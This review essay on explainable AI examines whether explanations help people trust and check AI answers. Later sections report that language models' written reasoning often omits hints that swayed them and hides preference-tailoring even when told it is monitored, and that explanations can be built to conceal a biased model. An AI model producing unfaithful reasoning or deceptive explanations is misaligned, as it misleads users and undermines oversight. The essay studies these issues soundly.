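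The evidence that interval explanations were clearly superior to the other types is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. In the first part of the experiment, people estimated prices significantly better with interval counterfactuals than with no explanation, while the improvement from point counterfactuals narrowly missed significance. There was no significant difference between the explanation types. People who had seen interval counterfactuals were also no better than the others at predicting the model's output. They may have estimated prices better only because they stayed closer to the model's prediction, without understanding the model any better.

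Small studies can make explanations look far more effective at raising trust. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (Sunny, 2025) reports that average trust in a simulated loan adviser was 2.98 out of 5 with no explanation and 4.22 with interactive explanations that people could question. But the study had only 15 participants across four groups, or about four per group, so one unusually trusting person could change a group's average a lot.

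### When higher trust is a gain

In the house-price experiment, following the model more often probably helped, because people tended to make larger errors when they set the price themselves. Relying on the model more would have made results worse if it had been less accurate than its users.

The court study shows the risk of not checking whether decisions are right. Suppose that 1,000 people lose AI-assisted cases and that 100 of those rulings are wrong. Without an explanation, 60% of the losers appeal. An explanation that reassures everyone equally lowers this to 45%. The courts avoid 135 appeals against correct rulings, but 15 people with a good case also give up. If 400 of the rulings are wrong, the same explanation prevents 90 appeals against correct rulings and leads 60 wronged people to give up. Trust rises by the same amount in both situations. An explanation that was useful to the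 people who lost would discourage appeals against correct rulings and help people with a good case see what went wrong.

Explanations can also help someone who intends to mislead. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (2024) reports that such systems can persuade people more than honest ones do, and can strengthen belief in misinformation. A deceptive system might therefore score well on a trust questionnaire. Atf and Lewis quote Cynthia Rudin and colleagues, who argue that interpretable models may create trust or distrust and "simply allow users to discern whether to trust them". By that standard, an explanation that leads people to reject a bad system has worked, even though it lowers the average trust score.

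## Do explanations help people tell right AI answers from wrong ones?

On average, people who see an AI system's answer with an explanation make only slightly better decisions than people who see the answer alone. The broadest evidence is Haag's meta-analysis of 27 articles on classification tasks, in which people choose between set options and each choice is right or wrong. The table gives the gaps between group averages in standard deviations, known as standardised mean differences (SMDs):

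| Comparison | SMD | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explained AI advice against no advice | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Explained AI advice against AI advice alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| – studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| – studies at high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| – feature attribution | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| – example-based explanations | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
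| – counterfactual explanations | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

Nearly all the benefit of explained advice comes from the AI's answer rather than the explanation. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, explained advice raises average accuracy by about five points compared with no advice, but by less than one point compared with the answer alone.

The true effect of explanations may be smaller still, because studies with weaker methods, such as those that did not make clear how they assigned people to groups, tended to report larger gains. The 17 studies at low risk of bias found an average effect that could easily be due to chance. When Haag left out the four studies at high risk, the overall effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. Feature attribution is the only one of the three kinds of explanation with an effect clearly above zero, but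 the differences between the kinds could easily be due to chance.

An earlier meta-analysis, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022), found much the same. It combined nine articles and estimated that explanations add 0.07 to AI advice alone, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.30. It also estimated that the true effect in a new study could be anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74, so explanations might help a good deal in one setting and do harm in another. The two meta-analyses share some of their studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent results would be. They also classify confidence scores differently, with the earlier one counting them as a kind of explanation and Haag counting them as part of ordinary AI advice.

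Both meta-analyses measure the accuracy of people's final decisions, which is only indirect evidence of whether people can tell right answers from wrong ones. As the example of the invented doctors in the section on measurement showed, accuracy can hold steady or even rise while people get worse at telling them apart. In one experiment on judging the fat content of food, people were right 46% of the time alone and 74% with explained AI advice, but the AI alone was right 75% of the time. An explanation that persuaded everyone to always follow the AI would therefore have raised accuracy to 75% without helping anyone spot the AI's mistakes.

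### When the AI is no better than its users

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, ruled out this shortcut by choosing cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. In their study, 1,626 crowd workers either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). About 100 people completed each version of each task. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews, and people working alone in pilot studies were right on 85% to 87%. On the LSAT questions, the AI was right 65% of the time and people 67%. Participants judging reviews earned a bonus if they got more than 90% right, which they could not do by always following the AI.

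Everyone who received help saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which highlighted influential words in a review or gave a short written argument for an LSAT answer. On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the answer and confidence score, and 88% when they also saw highlights for the AI's answer. People and the AI together did better than either did alone, but the highlights didn't detectably improve accuracy. Explanations didn't significantly improve it in the other two tasks either.

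Explaining the AI's answers had no overall effect on people's accuracy, but for beer reviews and LSAT questions it made them more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer in both cases.

Highlights could mislead people because they accurately show what supports the AI's answer but leave out what counts against it. Suppose a review opens with praise for a beer's smell and ends by calling the taste a disappointment. A classifier that wrongly labels the review positive will highlight the praise, and a hurried reader may stop there. Few participants seem to have used the highlights as a check. In a sample of participants' descriptions of how they had worked, 138 people mentioned using the explanations, but only 17 mentioned using them to check the AI's reasoning.

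Bansal and colleagues tried to fix the problem by showing evidence for the two most likely answers whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. People can doubt an answer without knowing the right one, and this method gives no warning when the AI is wrong but has high confidence.

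The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, people who saw an explanation of its answer were about 5% more accurate than people who saw only its confidence. The researchers point out that most of the AI's mistakes in this task were on reviews that people found easy. Participants learned after each review whether they had been right, so they could quickly see that the AI made obvious mistakes, and more of them reported ignoring it. Explanations may do less harm when people can already see that an answer is wrong.

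### Seeing inside a simple model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people do better when they can see a model's whole calculation, rather than the partial view that highlights give. In four experiments, 3,800 crowd workers estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple formula. Some people saw the formula and others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two facts about each apartment (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight. Everyone saw all eight facts and, for nearly every apartment, the same prediction.

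The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Those who saw the two-fact formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, so they understood it better than the others. But they followed its predictions for ordinary apartments no more closely than people who saw only the eight-fact model's predictions. Following the predictions more closely would have helped them, because the model was more accurate than they were.

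The last two apartments in the series were used to test whether people could spot a mistake. One was an invented one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so the two extra bathrooms raised its prediction by $700,000. People who could see the formula gave estimates closer to this inflated price than people who couldn't. The other was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People who saw the formula made larger errors on its price than people who saw only the prediction, and people who worked without a model made the smallest errors.

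The second experiment repeated the test with 750 people and prices closer to the US average, and again people who saw the formula corrected less of the model's mistake on the three-bathroom apartment. In the third, about 1,000 people priced every apartment themselves before being introduced to the model, and seeing the formula no longer affected how well they corrected it. The researchers suspected that the numbers in the formula had distracted people from the odd apartment, so in the fourth experiment they warned half of the 800 participants when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Seeing the formula again made people worse at correcting the model if they got no warning. People who were warned moved further from the inflated prices, and whether they had seen the formula made essentially no difference.

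This is good evidence that seeing how a model works can make its mistakes harder to notice, because the effect appeared in three experiments and disappeared when the researchers drew attention to the problem. It is weaker evidence of how often this happens, because the experiments covered only one task and a few very unusual apartments. Similarly, the bar charts in Hunsicker and colleagues' hiring experiment kept people's judgments closer to scores that were far too low.

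The formula did help Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who chose the odd apartments after reading it and seeing that it would overvalue extra bathrooms. A developer with time to study a model can likewise use its formula to predict where it will fail, but a user who is pricing one apartment and has no reason to question how the model values bathrooms is much less likely to do so.

### Reasons written by language models

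A language model can give its reasons in ordinary sentences, which might be easier to question than highlights or formulas. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested such explanations on students in two tasks. One used visual puzzles in which people pick the shape that completes a pattern, and the other used LSAT questions, as Bansal and colleagues had done.

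In the first puzzle study, 27 students gave an answer, saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation, so the effect of the explanation could be measured separately from that of the answer. The explanation was either a heatmap from an image model or a few lines of reasoning from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model. The analysis covers 206 puzzles on which the student and the AI at first disagreed. When the AI was wrong, students were right 33.7% of the time both before and after seeing the explanation. When the AI was right, their accuracy fell from 64.8% before the explanation to 62.0% after it. The study found no evidence that explanations helped students catch the AI's errors, but with so few students it could have missed a modest effect.

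In two further studies, 100 students solved puzzles and 80 answered LSAT questions, with different students getting different kinds of help. The AI was right on six of the ten items in each study. On the puzzles, seeing the AI's answer made students considerably more accurate than working alone, but adding written explanations, heatmaps or probabilities did not significantly improve accuracy further. Students who saw the probability the AI gave to each option had the highest accuracy and recovered from the most errors, but these differences could be due to chance.

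The LSAT results were much more favourable to explanations. Students who read the language model's explanations were the most accurate, ahead of those who saw probabilities or explanations written by experts. They were also the most likely to reach the right answer when the model was wrong. Probabilities were a poor guide because the model often gave its wrong answers high probabilities.

In the November 2026 version of their paper, Cohen and colleagues cautiously conclude that the best kind of support depends on the task. They suggest that written explanations suit LSAT questions because the questions are verbal arguments, whereas students have to translate a written explanation of a puzzle back into shapes. But the puzzle and LSAT studies also used different models and explanations of different quality, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't tell which difference mattered. The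 LSAT finding also depends on only four wrong answers, seen by small groups of students.

The result is still surprising, because written arguments for LSAT answers misled people in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues. The difference may be due to who wrote the arguments. In that experiment, the researchers wrote a polished argument for each wrong answer, in the same style as the argument for the right one. When a language model argues for its own wrong answer, it may leave a visible gap that an attentive student can find. Neither study tested this. If it is the reason, the advantage could shrink as models get better at writing convincing arguments.

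In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), people's accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5% after they read a language model's analysis. This before-and-after comparison can't show whether the reasons helped or whether people would have gained as much from the answer alone. Every model in the study also persuaded some people to make worse decisions.

### The cost of checking

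In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) give the most useful account of when explanations help. They argue that people who accept a wrong answer have often decided, perhaps without being aware of it, that checking is not worth the effort. An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone.

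In five studies, 731 crowd workers had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's suggested route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

In the first study, drawing the route reduced over-reliance in large mazes (50 by 50 squares). It made no clear difference in small mazes (10 by 10), which people could easily solve themselves, or in medium ones (25 by 25), where the researchers had expected it to help. Later studies varied how easy the explanation was to use. For example, a list of directions such as "left, up, right" contains the same information as a drawn route but takes longer to follow. Over-reliance fell more when explanations took less effort to use, and it also fell when the researchers paid people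 more for correct answers.

Vasconcelos and colleagues don't give a formula for deciding when to check, but their account amounts to a simple rule. Checking an answer is worthwhile if:

chance of an error × chance of catching it × stake > cost of checking

Suppose an AI system is wrong 20% of the time, the user would catch half of its errors, and putting an error right is worth 10 points to her. Checking is then worth up to 0.2 × 0.5 × 10 = 1 point of effort. The next table applies the rule to different tasks, keeping the same error rate and stake but using invented costs:

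| Task | Chance of catching an error | Checking is worth | Checking costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze, exit only | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Small maze, exit and route | 1 | 2 | 0.3 |
| Large maze, exit only | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Large maze, exit and route | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Prediction about a stranger, with reasons | 0.05 | 0.1 | 1 |

Someone who follows the rule will check small mazes whether or not she sees the route, so the explanation makes no difference for them. She will check large mazes only if she sees the route, because otherwise she would have to solve them from scratch. This is roughly what happened in the first study.

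The last row could be a prediction that a stranger will repay a loan. An explanation might list his income, his debts and his years in the same job, all of which might be sensible to consider. But the user can't check that these reasons lead to the outcome, as she can check that a route leads to an exit. Checking might even make her decisions worse. Four in five of the system's predictions are right, and if she doubts and overturns 5% of those, she loses 0.8 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.4 points on average, more than the 0.1 she gains by catching errors.

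The rule also suggests why explanations sometimes increase over-reliance. People have to guess how likely an error is, and a fluent explanation can make a system seem more competent. If a user's estimate of the error rate falls from 20% to 5%, checking a large maze seems worth only 0.5 points, and she may not trace the route even though it is in front of her. So an explanation can make checking both easier and seemingly less necessary. A system that really is more accurate also leads people to check less, with good reason, so they will miss a larger share of the few mistakes it makes.

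*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) uses a related idea to make sense of the conflicting experiments. It argues that an explanation improves a decision only as far as it lets the person verify the answer. It compares mazes with AI explanations to problems in computer science that are slow to solve but whose solutions are quick to check. On this view, even an inaccurate system can be useful. Suppose an AI picks the right one of 1,000 categories only 10% of the time, but its explanations always show whether it is right. A person who is 80% accurate alone can accept the AI's correct answers and work out the rest, which raises their accuracy to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%.

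Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanations allowed people to verify answers. The explanations allowed this in five results, from tasks that included mazes and trivia questions, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, the pair did not beat the better partner. In the remaining three, the pair beat the better partner even without explanations.

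The split is striking, but Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, already knowing how the experiments had turned out. Some of their decisions are debatable. For example, they put the written arguments for LSAT questions in the group that people can't verify, but Cohen and colleagues later found that such arguments could help students recover from errors. Fok and Weld themselves describe verification as a matter of degree. The maze studies are stronger evidence because they directly varied how much effort checking took.

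This account may also explain why Haag found no significant difference between kinds of explanation, since the same kind can make an answer easy to check in one task but not in another. Fok and Weld compare two uses of highlighted text. If someone asks where Albert Einstein was born and the AI highlights a sentence in a trusted encyclopedia saying that he was born in Ulm, the reader can check the answer by reading that sentence. If the AI highlights the praise in a mixed film review, the reader still has to read the rest. Haag gives a similar explanation, that the way a system presents its reasons has to suit the mental work the task requires.

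### Were the experiments fair to explanations?

People who think explanations help can object that many of these experiments were poor tests, because the participants were often lay people, the explanations were often bad, and in many of the tasks nobody could have checked the answer.

A person can verify an explanation only if she knows enough to recognise a mistake, and most participants were lay people. Experience with a task does not seem to be enough, though. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* describes an experiment in which 228 experienced evaluators screened nearly 50 entries to an MIT innovation challenge. Some had no AI help, some saw a language model's recommendation to pass or reject each entry, and some also read its reasons. According to iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, the recommendations alone improved decisions. Adding reasons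 made evaluators follow the model more and challenge its mistakes less, without improving their decisions further. The result resembles the one from crowd workers, but here a decision counted as correct if it matched the judgement of four experts, which is a less certain standard than the exit from a maze.

Evidence for the complaint about bad explanations is mixed. Bansal and colleagues addressed it by having one of the researchers choose the highlights for some participants. People rated these as more useful than the AI's highlights but did not make significantly better decisions with them. In the apartment experiments, the explanation was the model's actual formula, so it was completely accurate, yet it still made some mistakes harder to correct. In the maze studies, however, a drawn route worked better than a list of directions. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports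 that, in an experiment, radiologists made more accurate diagnoses with step-by-step reasoning from a language model than with other formats, and that a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice. Better explanations can therefore help, but users' ratings are a poor way to identify them.

The objection about tasks is the best supported, because the maze studies show that the same people's reliance can change when answers become easier to check. But it gives little reason to expect explanations to help with many of the decisions for which people most want them, such as whether to grant bail or a loan, because these depend on future events that nobody can check in advance. Fok and Weld imagine two loan applicants with identical details, for whom an AI system makes the same prediction. One repays and the other defaults. Any explanation based on those details will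 be the same for both, so it can't help a lender tell which prediction is wrong.

Mazes also make it unusually easy for explanations to help people spot errors. Vasconcelos and colleagues designed the AI's wrong routes to pass through a wall, so every mistake was visible, whereas a wrong medical or financial prediction may show no visible sign of error.

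## Can an explanation misrepresent how the system reached its answer?

Someone who uses an explanation to check an answer assumes that the explanation describes how the system reached that answer. A post-hoc explanation may not, and the reader usually cannot tell.

### How LIME explains a prediction

One of the best-known post-hoc procedures is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work on any classifier, since it only needs to send inputs to the model and read the outputs. It explains one prediction at a time, in four steps:

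1. Make many altered copies of the input, for instance by deleting random words from a text or greying out patches of a photograph.
2. Run the model on each copy and record the output.
3. Give each copy a weight, so that copies closer to the original count for more.
4. Fit a simple model to the weighted results, usually a sum of a few features. The size of each feature's contribution is the explanation.

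Suppose a sepsis system gives every patient a risk of 0.10, except those who have both high lactate and a fast heart rate, who get 0.25. A simplified version of LIME explains the score of a patient with both by replacing one or both readings with normal values:

| Version of the patient | Weight | System's risk | Simple model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High lactate, fast heart rate | 1 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
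| High lactate only | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Fast heart rate only | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Neither | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

The best-fitting sum starts at 0.03 and adds 0.10 for high lactate and 0.10 for a fast heart rate. A doctor reading it would conclude that high lactate raises the risk by 0.10 whatever the heart rate, but in this system high lactate makes no difference unless the heart rate is also fast. The sum's estimates are fairly close to the system's outputs, but it misrepresents how the system works.

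Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model behaves in a complicated way even close to the input, there may be no simple sum that describes it faithfully, though LIME can at least measure how well the sum fits the altered copies of the input. They also point out that the features used in an explanation may be unsuitable. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", a list of important patches cannot show this, because the colour covers the whole image.

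Other errors come from chance and from the user's settings. The altered copies are a random sample, so a second run can give a different explanation. The user also has to choose how quickly the weights fall as copies become less similar to the original. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns against overlooking these sources of uncertainty. A photograph with grey patches is also unlike anything in most models' training data, so the model's response to it may be a poor guide to how it handles real photographs.

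LIME can still work well. Ribeiro and colleagues tested it on simple classifiers that used at most ten words for any one text, so they knew which words mattered. LIME found more than 90% of them. Researchers can't run this check on a large neural network, because they don't know the correct explanation in advance.

### Plausible explanations and faithful ones

An explanation is plausible if it seems reasonable to the reader, and faithful if it describes what actually produced the output. An explanation can have either quality without the other. A faithful explanation of a bad model should look odd, and that oddness is useful.

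Ribeiro and colleagues showed this with a classifier they had deliberately trained badly. In its 20 training photographs, every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to call any animal on a snowy background a wolf. The researchers showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, including two mistakes, and 10 said they trusted it. After seeing explanations that highlighted the snow, only 3 did. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The study had no comparison group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations, but the size of the change and the students' answers suggest that the explanations caused it.

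Plausibility is much easier to judge than faithfulness, and people can easily mistake one for the other. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested heatmaps meant to explain an image classifier by replacing the classifier's learned weights with random numbers, one layer after another. A network with only random weights can't recognise anything, so a heatmap that depends on what the network has learned should change a great deal.

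Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM produced almost the same heatmaps however much of the network the researchers scrambled. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed the test because their heatmaps changed. Integrated Gradients still showed the outline of a bird after several layers had been scrambled, although the pattern of positive and negative contributions had disappeared. The researchers also ran an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a trained classifier, and its pictures looked strikingly similar to some of the heatmaps. A method can therefore produce a heatmap that outlines the bird without using anything the classifier has learned, even though the heatmap looks like evidence that the classifier relied on the bird.

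A later paper, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), found that the results of the scrambling test depend on the images. The researchers built pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed the test on these pictures, so it may be less flawed than it first appeared. But passing doesn't prove that a method is faithful, since a heatmap can change when the weights change and still highlight the wrong things.

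### When explanations disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) found in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* that different methods often give different explanations for the same prediction. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 22 almost always used more than one method to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Users might have more confidence in an explanation if several methods agreed on it.

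The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME, on tables of data, news articles and photographs. One of their measures is the share of top features that two explanations have in common, and a stricter one counts only the shared features that have the same rank. If one method ranks lactate, heart rate and age highest, and another ranks lactate, temperature and heart rate highest, they share two of three features, but only lactate has the same rank in both.

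For a neural network that classified news articles, most pairs of explanation methods agreed on the identity and position of fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. Agreement was higher for a model that predicted whether defendants would reoffend, but that model used only seven features. Any two lists of five features out of seven must share at least three, so some of that agreement was guaranteed. On photographs, LIME and a related method called KernelSHAP agreed closely about which regions mattered, while two methods that score individual pixels produced almost unrelated rankings.

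Explanation methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they measure different things. Some measure how the output responds to a tiny change in a feature and others measure what happens when the feature is removed, and a model can be sensitive to one and not the other. But a user who sees either result labelled as the reason for a prediction won't know which was measured. Specialists seem to have no good way to choose between methods. In 86% of responses to a follow-up study, they either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or admitted they didn't know what to do. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them. This would remove the visible conflict, but the methods could still agree on a wrong explanation.

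Doctors and nurses may worry less about such conflicts than data scientists do. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units. The researchers showed them a prototype that warns of a patient's deterioration up to eight hours ahead. Each warning came with the three main factors behind it according to each of two methods. For one patient, the first method ranked the vital sign that had triggered the alarm first, while the second left it out. For another patient, both methods listed the right vital sign but ranked it differently.

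The clinicians generally didn't mind the discrepancies as long as the warning was accurate. One senior nurse would take any warning seriously "even if the explanation's not that great", because the staff would examine the patient anyway. This is sensible when an unnecessary examination does much less harm than a missed deterioration. However, every warning in the interviews was correct, and staff on a real ward don't know in advance whether a warning is correct. We therefore can't tell from the study whether a plausible but unfaithful explanation would make clinicians slower to recognise a false alarm. It might, because 12 of the 14 said they trusted a tool more when it fitted their own way of thinking.

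### An explanation built to mislead

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) tested whether a misleading explanation could persuade people to trust a biased model. They asked 47 law students which facts a model should use to predict whether a defendant released on bail would flee or reoffend. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to use previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender, ignored the other two, and was right about 83% of the time.

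They also wrote three sets of simple rules that imitated the model. Each of 41 students saw either the model itself or one of the imitations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it:

| What students saw | Uses race and gender | Uses jail and court record | Matches the model's predictions | Would trust it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
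| Imitation with all four facts | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Imitation with none of the four | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Imitation with the preferred facts only | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

The imitations could leave out race and still match the model because other facts carry much of the same information. Suppose, as an extreme case, that everyone in one district belongs to one racial group and everyone in the next district to another. A model that decides by race and an explanation that mentions only the district will agree on every defendant, although the explanation gives the wrong reason. Lakkaraju and Bastani call the match between predictions "fidelity", but an explanation with perfect fidelity can still misrepresent how the model decides.

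Each group had only about ten students, so the percentages are rough, but the gap is too wide to attribute to chance. It appeared even though the researchers had warned the students that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. The experiment shows that someone could deliberately use explanations to hide a model's bias, but it didn't measure how often ordinary explanations hide bias by accident. The researchers also let six other students explore how the model treated defendants of different races and genders, and only one trusted the model. Being able to ask questions may therefore protect people, though six is a very small group.

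### The written reasoning of language models

Language models often write out their reasoning step by step before answering, which researchers call a chain of thought. Unlike a LIME explanation, this text comes before the answer, and the model can use it to reach the answer. But the text can leave out what determined the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers examined the way the model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Part of its internal calculation looked up the approximate sum of two numbers of about that size. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the standard school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

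*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) provides the best-known early evidence that an explanation can misrepresent how a system reached its answer. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team put example multiple-choice questions in the prompt, with the right answer always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position for new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their written reasoning never mentioned the pattern and instead supported whichever answer they had picked.

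Those models were not trained to reason at length, but many later ones, called reasoning models, are. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) tested two reasoning models by adding hints to exam questions, such as a suggested answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Even so, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention such cues significantly more often than other models do.

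Newer models vary widely in how often they acknowledge hints that sway their answers. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) put similar hints into 498 questions for 12 open-weight models. Depending on the model, they acknowledged the hints that had swayed them 39.7% to 89.9% of the time, and model family and training method predicted the rate better than size did. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' working notes but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement, though final answers are also shorter and leave out much else. Either way, a user who reads only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

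A planted hint in the question is also an unusually easy test. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) studied 15 openly available models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. In one scenario, a model advises on a county board's vote about resettling refugees and has information about the user's political views. That information appears either in the user's message or in a software tool's output. It is given either as a plain summary or as raw emails and notes from which the model has to infer the views.

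When an answer followed the user's preference, all 15 models were less likely to record in their reasoning a decision to tailor it if they had learned the preference from a tool rather than from the user's message. They were also less likely to do so if they had to infer the preference. The gap between message and tool ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points, and telling models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably close it. Another language model judged whether the reasoning recorded a decision. A second judge gave higher rates for every model, so the direction of the gaps is more certain than their exact size. The results may not apply to closed models such as the latest versions of Claude and GPT.

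*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful even if it leaves out a hint. Any readable account has to omit something, and a hint may lead a model to a line of argument that does produce its answer. This is a fair objection to treating the percentages as a measure of honesty, but it matters less to a user who wants to know whether she would have got the same answer without revealing her politics. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning when no hints were planted.

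An explanation can look better without being more faithful. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to explain their decisions by describing a change to the input that would have led to a different decision. Researchers can check such an explanation by making the change. Larger models gave more faithful explanations, but one way of prompting the models made their explanations look more like those people give and also made them less faithful.

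### Reading a model's internal activity

Developers can also try to translate a model's internal activity into words instead of relying on the explanation it writes. Jack Lindsey, in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has been hard to obtain, while translation into text is proving more tractable. Anthropic already runs some monitors based on such tools, but the team says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

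In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether three tools that read a model's internal activity help to explain its behaviour. One tool describes that activity in ordinary sentences. The researchers first collected real examples of odd behaviour. For example, the model Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed two misleading labels in the code. They then asked an AI agent to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. The agent did no better with any of the tools than with the conversation alone.

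The tools usually detected both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. The descriptions in ordinary sentences explicitly stated a cause for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. This may be why such tools can be useful for monitoring, which only requires detecting that a model is representing something worrying, but poor at explaining what made the model act.

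### What a convincing explanation is worth

An explanation is evidence that an answer is right only if the system is less likely to produce such a convincing one when the answer is wrong. Suppose a system is right 80% of the time and gives convincing reasons for 90% of its answers, whether they are right or wrong. A user who reads convincing reasons should still think the answer has an 80% chance of being right. If the system gave convincing reasons for 90% of its right answers but only 45% of its wrong ones, the chance would rise to about 89%:

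(0.8 × 0.9) ÷ (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.45) ≈ 0.89

The reader can't tell these two systems apart by studying one explanation. Somebody has to collect explanations of wrong answers and see how convincing they are. The reader can't detect bias from one explanation either, because the rules that reassured the law students would have looked just as good if the bail model had been fair.

### Simple models, or no explanations at all

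The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues for avoiding this problem by using models that need no separate explanation. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she points out that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong in some cases, because if it matched the original model's calculation perfectly, nobody would need the original. She also disputes the assumption that simple models are less accurate, arguing that a well-built one can often do as well as a complex one on tables of meaningful facts, such as age and criminal record.

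One objection to using only simple models is that they can't do many of the tasks for which people most want AI. No short formula can recognise a tumour in a scan or write a letter as well as a large neural network can. Simple models can also be hard to understand. Ribeiro and colleagues note that nobody can take in a sum with hundreds of terms. Even a short formula may not help its users. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' apartment experiments, people who saw the formula were worse at correcting its mistakes. The philosopher Will Fleisher, whom Barez and colleagues cite, questions whether an inexact explanation is a bad one. Scientists learn from idealised models that leave out friction or air resistance, and a simplified account of an AI system might give understanding in the same way.

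Fleisher's reply shows that Rudin's first argument is weaker than it seems, because an explanation can be wrong in ways that don't matter. But a physicist using an idealised model knows what it leaves out and when that will matter, while someone reading a heatmap usually doesn't. For decisions based on a small table of facts, it therefore seems reasonable to try a simple model first and to require evidence that a complex one is more accurate.

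*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a position paper signed by about 50 researchers, calls for the field to stop trying to win users' trust with post-hoc explanations of complex models. It argues that an explanation of a large neural network that is simple enough for most users to follow can't be faithful to the model. It adds that explanations tend to be least accurate for borderline cases, where users need them most.

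The paper also warns that people mistake facts about a model for facts about the world. A loan model might use an applicant's age only to correct other figures that vary with age. A faithful explanation would show that age matters to the model, and a reader could easily conclude that older or younger people are more likely to default, even if age is unrelated to default.

Afroogh and colleagues propose that qualified experts test systems and certify their outputs, and that designers adapt systems to particular groups of users. These measures would replace explanations for users, but specialists would still study how models work, and developers could still use explanation tools to find faults. The rest of the proposal concerns the scientific standards that AI-generated knowledge should meet.

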